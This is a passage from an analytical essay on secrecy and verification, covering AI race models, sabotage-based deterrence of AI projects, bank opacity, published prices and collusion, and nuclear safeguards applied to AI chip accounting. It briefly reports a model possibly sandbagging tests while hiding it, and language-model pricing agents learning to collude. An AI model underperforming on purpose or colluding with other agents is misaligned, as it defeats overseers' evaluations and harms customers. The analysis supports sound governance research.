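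People may also react differently from the teams in the models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought players faster progress but added to their own risk of a loss, which was capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players' unsafe behaviour depended partly on their early choices, what their opponents did and the fear of falling behind. The experiment varied the risk rather than what players knew about each other, so it did not test secrecy directly, but it casts some doubt on the idea that a team will relax when it learns it can no longer win.

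The danger also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that other work finds a larger gap more dangerous when enmity is high. Showing a bitter enemy that it is far behind might therefore make it desperate rather than careful.

### Deterrence that depends on seeing the target

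Submarines deter because an enemy cannot find them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a kind of deterrence for AI, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), that works only if rivals can find each other's projects. Under MAIM, a state would have less reason to try to dominate the world by building vastly superior AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

They think this deterrent already exists because spies can penetrate AI companies and large data centres are hard to defend. A rival could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the building. At the extreme, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

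The threat of sabotage can deter an AI project only if a rival notices the project in time, can distinguish it from ordinary AI services and can stop it, and if the builders expect the rival to act. Builders have no reason to fear sabotage if nobody can see their project, and poor information could lead a state to attack a harmless data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that states say in advance what they would attack and allow inspections, although inspections might also show a rival where to strike. AI inspectors could reduce that risk by examining code on site and reporting only whether the project complied with the rules.

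MAIM's proponents reject an international halt to AI development partly because nobody could verify it, but MAIM itself needs much of the information that verifying a halt would require. Its standard of evidence is easier to meet, since a state can sabotage a project based on its own spies' suspicions, whereas a treaty needs evidence that other countries will accept. However, states that act on suspicion will also make more mistakes.

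MAIM also depends on AI projects remaining easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think nobody could protect a project well enough to prevent sabotage. By their estimate, an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could still recruit insiders or attack it during construction. Their argument is good for today's largest data centres, but it would fail if a dangerous system needed much less computing power.

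Secret sabotage could also lead to false accusations. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for an attacker, but a state whose run failed by accident might blame its rival and retaliate. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that one side's reasonable precaution can look like aggression to the other. A submarine can stay hidden without doing anything to the enemy, but MAIM requires states to enter each other's computer systems regularly, which makes misunderstandings more likely.

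States might have reason to hold back even without the threat of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases the risks from AI and makes opponents more likely to race too, so a state that races may harm its own interests. But this argument can't restrain governments that don't believe it, which is what MAIM is meant to do.

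### Ignorance about rivals and ignorance about one's own AI

None of these arguments supports building AI that its own operator cannot understand. A hidden submarine deters an enemy because its owner controls it. Similarly, the small power in Baliga and Sjöström's model knows whether it has weapons, though the big power is unsure.

The AI race models make the even stronger assumption that each team chooses its safety level and knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. When Armstrong and colleagues suppose that a team does not know its own capability, the team is uncertain only about its chance of winning and still knows how safe its AI will be.

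Real developers don't have this knowledge. OpenAI, for example, conceded that it probably could not reliably catch GPT-6 Astra if the model deliberately did badly on a test and tried to hide that it was doing so. Suppose the stronger team in the earlier example aims for a safety level of 0.6, but its tests miss a flaw and the true level is 0.4. The chance of disaster rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and the team gains no extra speed. Because it does not know about the flaw, it has no reason to slow down.

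This kind of ignorance would also weaken MAIM. If a government's own engineers do not know what their AI system will do, the government cannot honestly assure a rival that the project is harmless, and the rival cannot find out by stealing the developer's files.

Secrecy towards rivals can make it harder for developers to understand their own systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A company that hides a project from foreign competitors may also keep it from outside researchers who could have found its flaws. It could avoid some of this by publishing safety methods and accounts of failures while keeping quiet about how close it is to its next model. It couldn't fully separate the two, since a detailed account of what an AI system did wrong often reveals what it can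 do.

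## Secret-keeping banks and published prices: when opacity steadies a market

Nobody can experiment on nuclear deterrence, so the case for hidden submarines rests largely on reasoning. Markets provide better evidence because regulators have sometimes published information about one group of firms but not another, or begun publishing on a known date, and economists have studied the effects. In some of these cases secrecy calmed depositors or kept prices down, but in the 2008 financial crisis it worsened the panic.

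### Why a bank might keep secrets from its depositors

People treat bank deposits as money because 100 dollars in the bank is worth 100 dollars to everyone. But the bank has lent most of that money out, and the value of its loans can rise or fall. In *Banks as Secret Keepers*, Dang, Gorton and colleagues (2017) argue that banks can turn risky loans into something like cash because they keep the details of those loans secret.

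Suppose a bank uses Anna's deposit to make a loan that will be worth 120 after two years with a probability of 90 per cent, and only 20 otherwise. Anna needs 100 after one year. Ben arrives that year with 100 to spare. While nobody knows how the loan will turn out, its average value is

0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 20 = 110,

so Ben is willing to deposit his 100, and the bank can use it to pay Anna. In return, the bank promises Ben 108.9 if the loan succeeds and 20 if it fails, which averages 100. Anna can have the remaining 11.1 from a successful loan in the second year.

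If the loan's true value comes out after one year, buyers will pay 120 for a good loan but only 20 for a bad one.

| | Loan succeeds (90%) | Loan fails (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, if the news stays secret | 100 on time, 11.1 later | 100 on time |
| Ben, if the news stays secret | 108.9 | 20 |
| Anna, if the news comes out early | 120 | 20 |

Anna receives 110 on average either way, but with early news one in ten depositors in her position is 80 short. The news also comes too late to improve the lending decision. Dang and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that releasing information early can destroy opportunities for insurance, because nobody will insure against a loss already known to be happening.

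Secrecy moves the loss on the bad loan from Anna to Ben, who can wait and earns a better return for taking the risk.

Ben therefore has a reason to investigate. If he knew that the loan was bad, he would keep his money and save 80. That would happen one time in ten, so the knowledge is worth 8 to him on average. He will leave the secret alone only if

chance of failure × his loss in a failure ≤ cost of finding out.

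If finding out costs 12, Ben will not investigate. But if a recession doubles the chance of failure to 20 per cent, the knowledge is worth 16, so he will. The loan would still be worth 100 on average, just enough for the bank to pay Anna and attract Ben if nobody investigated. Secrecy can therefore last for years and then break down suddenly, before any loan has failed.

A bank can protect its secret by promising less. If investigating cost only 4, the bank could promise Anna 60 and keep 40 of Ben's deposit in cash. Ben could then lose at most 40, so investigating would be worth no more than it cost. Banks do best with loans that rarely fail and are hard for outsiders to assess. Companies that are riskier or easier to assess tend to do better by selling shares, whose prices reflect news at once.

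The model leaves out bank runs and misconduct by bankers. It also assumes that even the bank cannot interpret the details that would show whether a loan will fail, so the bank isn't deceiving anyone. A real bank might know that its loans are bad, and secrecy would then let it keep making them.

### Withholding bank accounts during a panic

American banks practised this kind of secrecy long before economists modelled it. Before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, private associations called clearing houses settled payments between the banks of a city. The New York Clearing House normally published weekly figures for each member. In several panics it published only combined totals, and it issued loan certificates that the members jointly guaranteed. Depositors could no longer pick out the weak banks, but the clearing house could still inspect every member's books.

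A difference between two regulators in 1933 shows whether such a policy kept money in the banks. New York's state regulator stopped collecting and publishing the balance sheets of state-chartered banks for two years, while the national regulator continued to do so for nationally chartered banks in the state. *The Value of Opacity in a Banking Crisis* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020) describes how the economists Haelim Anderson and Adam Copeland compared the two groups. They used a commercial directory that bankers subscribed to but ordinary depositors rarely saw, and left out New York City and other financial centres so that the banks would be similar.

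Deposits moved in much the same way in both groups until 1933. The state banks then lost less, which left their deposits about 4 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. The advantage disappeared in 1934, when federal deposit insurance began and households had much less reason to care about a bank's financial statements. *Information management in times of crisis* (Anderson and Copeland, 2023) confirms that the state banks had smaller outflows.

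This is fairly strong evidence that secrecy helped the banks that had it, but weaker evidence that it helped the banking system, because some depositors may have moved their money from national banks to state banks. The regulators' policies also followed a national bank holiday, after which the authorities allowed only banks they judged sound to reopen. Depositors therefore had some reason to trust a bank even if they could not see its accounts.

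Central banks face a similar choice when they make emergency loans. *Fighting Crises with Secrecy* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2020) argues that keeping borrowers' names secret raises the perceived average quality of banks' assets, which prevents runs. Borrowing would make a bank look weak if it were known, so each bank has a reason to hide it. The central bank can limit how many banks borrow by lending less against their collateral.

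### The crisis of 2008 and the stress tests

In the 2008 crisis, investors did not know what certain assets were worth, which banks held them, or what the government would do with banks short of capital (the owners' funds that absorb losses). Morgan (2011), in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, regards this lack of information as the fundamental cause of the panic. Hidden losses at some banks made investors distrust many others, much as buyers withdrew during the flash crash because they could not tell what was wrong.

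Many of the doubtful assets were bundles of mortgages and other loans. Financial firms outside ordinary banking had used them to back short-term debt that investors treated like cash. Dang and colleagues point out that the bundles suited this use because they were complex and had no traded shares whose prices would reveal news about them. When house prices fell, that complexity made it hard to show which bundles were still sound.

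In February 2009 the US government announced a stress test of the 19 largest bank holding companies. Supervisors estimated how much each would lose in a recession worse than expected, and on 7 May they published the results bank by bank. Ten companies had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, called the test "one of the critical turning points in the financial crisis" because it gave investors credible information about losses. He was not a neutral judge, since he chaired the Federal Reserve, which helped run the test.

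Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, found that shares in the ten banks with capital shortfalls rose relative to the others when the results came out. The researchers had expected the news to hurt those banks. They conclude that investors had mostly worked out which banks had shortfalls, but not how large they were. The larger a bank's shortfall was relative to what investors had expected, the worse its return. Most likely, many shortfalls were smaller than people had feared, though economists disagree about whether the results moved share prices at all.

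The effect of the information is also hard to separate from that of the money that came with it. Banks that could not raise capital privately could get it from the government. Shares in the weaker banks had already risen in late February, before anyone had seen results, when the government published the terms of this offer and Bernanke said it would not use the test as a reason to nationalise banks. The government was also guaranteeing bank debt and lending heavily. If it had published the shortfalls without offering a way to fill them, it might have shown depositors and lenders which banks to withdraw their money from.

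After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Liberty Street Economics compared it and Signature Bank with the small rural banks of the early 1930s, because both groups relied on a concentrated set of uninsured depositors. It concluded that managing information about their accounts was crucial. *Voluntary Disclosure in the Face of Bank runs*, a study of the weeks after the collapse, found that banks' vulnerability to panic strongly influenced what they disclosed and when, and interprets this as support for the theory that disclosure can prevent runs. But banks with reassuring news had the most reason to publish it, so their choices do not show that compulsory disclosure would have calmed depositors at every bank.

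Even after the success of 2009, the Federal Reserve published the results of its stress tests but not the full models behind them. Bankers complained that the models were a black box. Bernanke replied that if the models were public, banks might copy them to be sure of passing, which would create a "model monoculture" with a single common weakness. Keeping the models secret therefore protected against a common-mode failure. AI evaluators have a similar reason to keep some test questions private, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass without making it safer.

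### How published prices helped Danish concrete firms

Danish suppliers of ready-mixed concrete used to publish list prices and then give many customers large, confidential discounts. In October 1993 the national competition authority decided to publish the prices individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. It hoped builders would compare prices and push them down.

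Instead, average prices rose by 19 per cent between January and October 1994 (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997, *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*), while consumer prices rose by only 1.9 per cent over the first three quarters of that year. The authority released its first figures on 8 April and its second on 5 July. The change was clearest around the city of Aarhus, where prices at four plants rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July. Those prices had differed from their average by as much as 30 per cent, but by the end of the period they differed by only 2 to 4 per cent, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

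Published prices can help sellers because a secret discount is the easiest way to cheat on a high price. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a month while both charge a high price. A firm that secretly undercuts the other earns 18 a month until its rival finds out, and then a price war leaves each with 2. Cheating therefore gains 8 a month during the detection lag and loses 8 a month afterwards. If each firm values next month's profit at a fraction *d* of this month's, and the detection lag is *L* months, cheating does not pay as long as

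*d*^*L* ≥ 1/2.

With *d* at 0.9, the firms can sustain the high price if the lag is six months, but not if it is seven. They do not need to meet or agree on anything, as long as each expects the other to notice a price cut and respond.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering, and concrete production was almost 20 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1993, but still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was more than 50 per cent above the 1994 level, plants had used only about 41 per cent of their capacity, so a capacity shortage in 1994 is unlikely. Wages barely changed and cement became cheaper.

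The study's main weakness is that it lacks a comparison group, because Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing. Prices rose less in the other two regions. This fits their explanation, since the authority sampled only half the plants around Copenhagen, and the plants in Northern Jutland were too far apart to compete much. The timing and the convergence of prices in Aarhus make a good but not conclusive case. The authority stopped publishing prices in December 1996, after finding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by rising.

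High prices were unusually easy to maintain in the concrete market. Lorries normally carry concrete no more than about twenty miles, so a builder typically had fewer than five plants to choose from, and new firms rarely entered. Published prices are more likely to help customers in markets that have many sellers and are easy for new ones to enter.

The suppliers' own trade association probably could not have done the same. Firms that give secret discounts have a reason to lie about them, so rivals would not have trusted voluntary reports. The authority collected actual invoices, which made its figures believable. Reliable verification could likewise help rival AI developers keep an agreement to slow down. Unlike a cartel, which harms its customers, such an agreement might protect everyone else.

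### Pricing programs and AI agents

Software can shorten the time firms take to detect a rival's price cut from months to seconds. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated markets in which simple learning programs repeatedly set prices and could see what their rivals had charged. The programs were not told to collude and could communicate only through prices, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rivals cut theirs too, and then all of them gradually returned to the high price.

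Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, but language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language-model agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Their written plans suggest that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

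Sellers can coordinate more easily in a simulated market with few sellers and steady demand than in most real markets. Still, the experiments raise a problem for competition law, under which investigators usually look for an agreement between people. They might find only programs that each responded sensibly to public prices. If the sellers all used the same model, their programs might also respond to a price cut in the same way without having learned anything about one another.

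Sellers would find it harder to coordinate if they couldn't see each other's prices, but customers need to see those prices to find bargains easily. A regulator could instead require sellers to give it the full record of prices and instructions in confidence. It could then look for signs of collusion without giving sellers the rapid, reliable reports on rivals that helped the Danish firms.

### When agents can read each other's code

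Open-source game theory studies what happens when programs can read each other's code before they act. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When they play once and cannot see each other's plans, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed programs that can escape this trap. One follows the rule "cooperate if the other program's code is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". Two copies of it cooperate and get 3 each. If one player switched to any other program, the opponent's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. This makes the arrangement stable, but a single extra space in one copy would cause both programs to defect.

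Later researchers designed a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, though their reasoning appears circular. If a proof existed that both would cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove this conditional statement can also prove that both programs will cooperate. This holds even if different people wrote the programs in different ways.

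The same ability could let two sellers collude from the first day, without any record of past prices, by running programs that charge a high price only if the other's code would do so too. If a program always cooperates, an opponent that reads its code can safely defect and take 5. Readable code also makes threats believable. Suppose two programs must agree on how to divide 100 or get nothing, and one visibly rejects any share below 90. The other does best to accept 10, but if both make that demand, neither gets anything.

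These results apply to short programs whose rules another program can analyse, not to inscrutable language models. But an opponent can exploit an open-weight model without understanding it, by running a copy, trying thousands of offers in private and then making the one that worked best. A company can prevent this by keeping its negotiating agent's parameters and instructions secret, but it then gives up one way to prove that the agent will honour its agreements.

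### Whether secrecy removes risk or postpones it

Secrecy is most likely to steady a financial system when most of what it hides is sound, outsiders would gain little by investigating, and someone with the power to act can still see what is hidden. The clearing houses could examine their members and make them share losses. US supervisors were less well informed in 2009, because secrecy before the crisis had kept information from them as well as from the public. Bernanke recalled that they had to start from the banks' own loss estimates because they could not yet produce fully independent ones.

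A run can ruin a sound bank by forcing it to sell good loans cheaply. Secrecy can prevent that harm by preventing the run, but it can only postpone the loss on a loan that has already gone bad. The delay helps if someone uses it to repair the bank or arrange insurance, as the US government did before 1934. Otherwise, managers may use the time to make more bad loans, which would make the eventual loss larger.

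Most flaws in AI systems are more like a bad loan than a bank run. Depositors who withdraw their money weaken the bank, but customers who stop using a faulty AI model reduce the harm it can do without making the fault worse. An AI company that conceals a dangerous tendency in its model therefore usually gains time for itself without making anyone safer.

The main exception is a weakness that attackers could exploit as soon as they heard of it. Security researchers often tell the developer about such a weakness privately and set a date for publishing it, which gives the developer time to fix it and a reason to do so promptly.

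## Nuclear safeguards, and accounting for AI chips

American clearing houses could hide banks' accounts from depositors during a panic because they still inspected the books themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, does something similar for states. Governments tell it in confidence what nuclear material they hold, and its inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons. These checks, which the IAEA calls safeguards, are an obvious model for verifying an agreement on AI, because AI chips are also physical objects that a government could declare and an inspector could count.

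### How safeguards work

Nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have accepted safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The checks have five parts:

1. The government declares its material. It sends the IAEA the design of each plant and an itemised list of what the plant holds, and reports later changes.
2. The plant's operator keeps accounts of everything that enters and leaves, and regularly compares them with what is actually there.
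3. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If inspectors seal a reactor core, for example, they need not check the fuel inside again until someone opens it.
4. Inspectors visit the plant. They count items such as fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
5. Analysts evaluate the country as a whole. They work out how it could plausibly obtain material for a bomb, then look for signs of this in its declarations, the inspection results and other information such as trade records and news reports.

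Nuclear Engineering International describes the accounts as the basic check and the seals and cameras as important additions to it. The central calculation is a material balance. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines "material unaccounted for" as

(opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock.

If a plant handles only separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, its records should match its stock exactly, and any discrepancy needs investigating. A plant that handles powder, liquid or gas cannot measure its stock exactly, so the IAEA expects some discrepancy even when nobody has taken anything.

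How much a discrepancy matters depends on what someone could do with the missing material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough for a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium, while for uranium it depends on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form needed for bombs. Uranium counts as highly enriched when that share reaches 20 per cent.

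The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the corresponding goals for how soon inspectors should detect a loss.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks, or 7–10 days if already metal | 1 month |
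| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks, or 7–10 days if already metal | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals set a maximum detection lag for each material. For separated plutonium, that lag is already longer than a well-prepared state would need to make the components, and the IAEA may relax the goals for countries where it has found no sign of secret activity.

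### Ten bombs' worth of measurement error

Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements have an error of 1 per cent, its accounts could easily be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

The smallest theft that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If 80 kg is the standard deviation of the error, and inspectors want no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they can react only to a shortfall above

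1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 132 kg.

The real loss has to be twice as large, about 263 kg, for the measured loss to have a 95 per cent chance of exceeding that level. Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of MIT did this calculation in 1990 for the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho and got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

Taking stock every month would cut the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kg if the error shrank in proportion, but that is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could take less than that each month. The calculation has not been tested in practice at Rokkasho. SRS Watch (2023) reported that the plant was 25 years behind schedule, and that Japan's power companies expected it to separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year if it reached full capacity.

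Smaller plants have had trouble accounting for their material. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kg was missing from the accounts. The instrument for measuring the stuck powder was uncertain by about 15 per cent, which for this amount is more than one significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. The missing amount did not fall below 10 kg until November 1996.

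At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody confirmed the leak for nine months. The plant's material accounts gave a warning before the safety instruments did, but only after eight months.

These cases show that accounting can be weak on its own. A thief would also have to get the plutonium past cameras, seals and guards, so the chance of catching one is higher than Miller's figure implies. Lyman's main complaint is that inspectors and operators could argue over a discrepancy for years without anyone treating it as a violation.

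### Iraq and the problem of incomplete declarations

Even perfect accounts cover only the material that a government has declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors who visited its declared sites before 1991 found the declared material where it should have been. After the Gulf War that year, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre where inspectors had regularly checked the parts that Iraq declared.

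In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to make sure that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol in 1997, an agreement that states can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must tell the IAEA about more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines, and let inspectors visit more places, often at short notice. Inspectors can also take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. The same reforms led the IAEA to evaluate each country as a whole.

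The protocol makes a secret programme harder to hide, but according to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that it does not guarantee inspectors will find one. An AI chip registry could likewise be correct about every declared data centre and still miss an undeclared one, which inspectors would have to find by other means, such as satellite images.

### What inspectors lost in Iran

Safeguards also depend on an unbroken record, which the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors who have watched a container since they last measured it know what is inside. If they lose sight of it for long enough, they have to measure everything in it again, and they may have to find the container first.

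Inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that nobody has inspected the plant and that its exact location is still unconfirmed.

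Inspectors regained some access to Iran's nuclear sites, then lost most of it. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities. But CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reported that they still could not enter the bombed sites at Fordow and Natanz. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Since that month inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power station, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

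The IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, covers 440.9 kg of Iranian uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels. Inspectors cannot verify where any of it is. If all of the 440.9 kg is at 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of this material, but it has not found that Iran has done so. It aims to detect a loss of such material within a month, but by the date of the report inspectors had been unable to check for 17 months.

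The obstacle to inspecting Iran's nuclear sites is political. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) quotes four Western governments saying that no technical reason prevents access. The day before, Iran, Russia and China declared that full inspections could resume only once the attacks and threats ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Inspectors were still shut out two months later.

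Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. Whether or not Iran's accusation is true, a government that expects an inspection report to help its enemies choose targets has a reason to keep inspectors out. This is a serious problem for mutual assured AI malfunction, the proposal that states deter one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, because its proponents also want states to allow inspections.

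### Counting chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because they are separate items, and each can have a serial number. A data centre's opening stock plus deliveries, minus the chips it has scrapped or sold, should equal the number in the building. The expected discrepancy is zero, so even one missing chip needs an explanation, though the reason is usually routine, such as a repair.

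The AI equivalent of a significant quantity would be the number of chips that could train a dangerous model before anyone noticed they were gone. Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s). Suppose that a training run achieves 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, or about 7.78 million seconds, 100,000 of these chips would produce

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

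If 5,000 of the chips disappeared, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 59 days. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses a systemic risk. By the IAEA's logic, inspectors would need to check the stock at least every two months.

They would not have to look at every chip. If 5 per cent of the chips on a list are missing and an inspector asks to see 60 chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

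1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent.

If the same 5,000 chips went missing, an inspector would notice more easily in one cluster than in a national registry. In a registry of 10 million chips, they would be one in 2,000, and the inspector would have to check about 6,000 chips to have the same chance of noticing.

Owners of AI chips could cheat in ways the IAEA already knows from nuclear plants. A state can falsify its records, replace real items with dummies or borrow material from another site during an inspection. Inspectors could visit several data centres at the same time to prevent borrowing, and a secret digital key in each chip would let them tell real chips from dummies. They could also copy the IAEA's "transit matching", which compares one site's reported shipments with another's reported receipts. Comparing a chipmaker's sales records with a buyer's declarations would reveal whether the buyer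 had declared only half of a delivery.

The more basic problem is that an owner can break a rule without any chips going missing. The 100,000 H100s in the example could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days without leaving their racks. Someone making a bomb, by contrast, must eventually take plutonium out of the civilian plant or process it there in ways that inspectors might notice. Inspectors therefore have to check the workload as well as count the chips, and checking the workload is much harder to do without exposing the owner's secrets.

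### Which IAEA tools could carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The paper considers how technically difficult each would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start. It discusses three tools in detail:

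- A database of public information gets a high rating for feasibility. The IAEA's own version gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. An AI version could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for instance about uranium exports. AI companies already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks, and could add incident reports or the detailed results of attempts to get past their safeguards.
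- An inventory of hardware gets a low rating. Data centre operators would report their chips, servers, networking and cooling equipment in confidence to an international body. No such body exists, and it would need the power to compel them.

The easiest of these tools gives the weakest evidence. A public database contains only what somebody has published, and a voluntary report only what a company wants to disclose. Neither would have revealed the Medicare breach during the weeks when OpenAI knew about it but Australia did not. Only the inventory resembles nuclear accounting, and Krawec considers it sound in principle but not yet feasible.

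Weak sources are more useful when combined. Krawec argues that the IAEA works because it compares what states report with what its inspectors find and what outsiders publish. A company that under-reported its chips could be exposed by its supplier's records, a satellite image of its cooling equipment or an employee's careless post. But the ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the low rating depends mostly on politics, which can change. In the United States, laws against smuggling may provide some of the legal power that a registry would need.

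### Location checks and smuggling

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but some have reached it anyway. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves as the options.

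Timing a chip's reply to a server can show the maximum distance between them. Data in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be within 1,000 km of it. A chip in Beijing, some 4,500 km away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. The owner could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but could not make it seem closer unless someone had extracted the chip's secret key and was using it to answer from a machine nearer the server.

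The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. This rests on Foster's memory, and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but the company's later actions make it believable. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery.

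This is the closest thing to chip safeguards so far, but the seller largely runs it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. Nvidia also chose which customers to cover. 100,000 chips would fill only one large data centre.

Congress may soon write tougher chip controls into law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the annual defence package. The package had not yet passed, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. That week senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how closely the company had followed the export rules. Without a complete registry of chips, neither Nvidia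 nor the senators could settle the question by subtracting the chips they could locate from the recorded total, as a nuclear inspector would with stored fuel.

Location checks would also not show who is using a chip. Unlike plutonium, chips can be used remotely, so a customer in a restricted country can rent them over the internet while they stay in a permitted location. The US Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access, and Nvidia says it is applying them. All these measures let the United States check compliance with its own export rules. An agreement between the United States and China would also require a way for China to check what American companies do with their chips, which none of these measures provides.

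### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Krawec notes that many people have dismissed an "IAEA for AI" because of differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. He takes no position on whether to create one, but argues that individual tools may still be worth borrowing. That is a fair answer to critics who reject the whole comparison, but three differences would affect almost any tool based on counting chips.

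Anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters can copy them in full, which is impossible with plutonium. Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after it has finished may therefore be too late to contain the model, even if they recover every chip. Defenders of chip accounting reply that a copied model still needs chips to run. Chip accounting therefore helps against a large swarm of hacking agents, but not if a few copies are enough.

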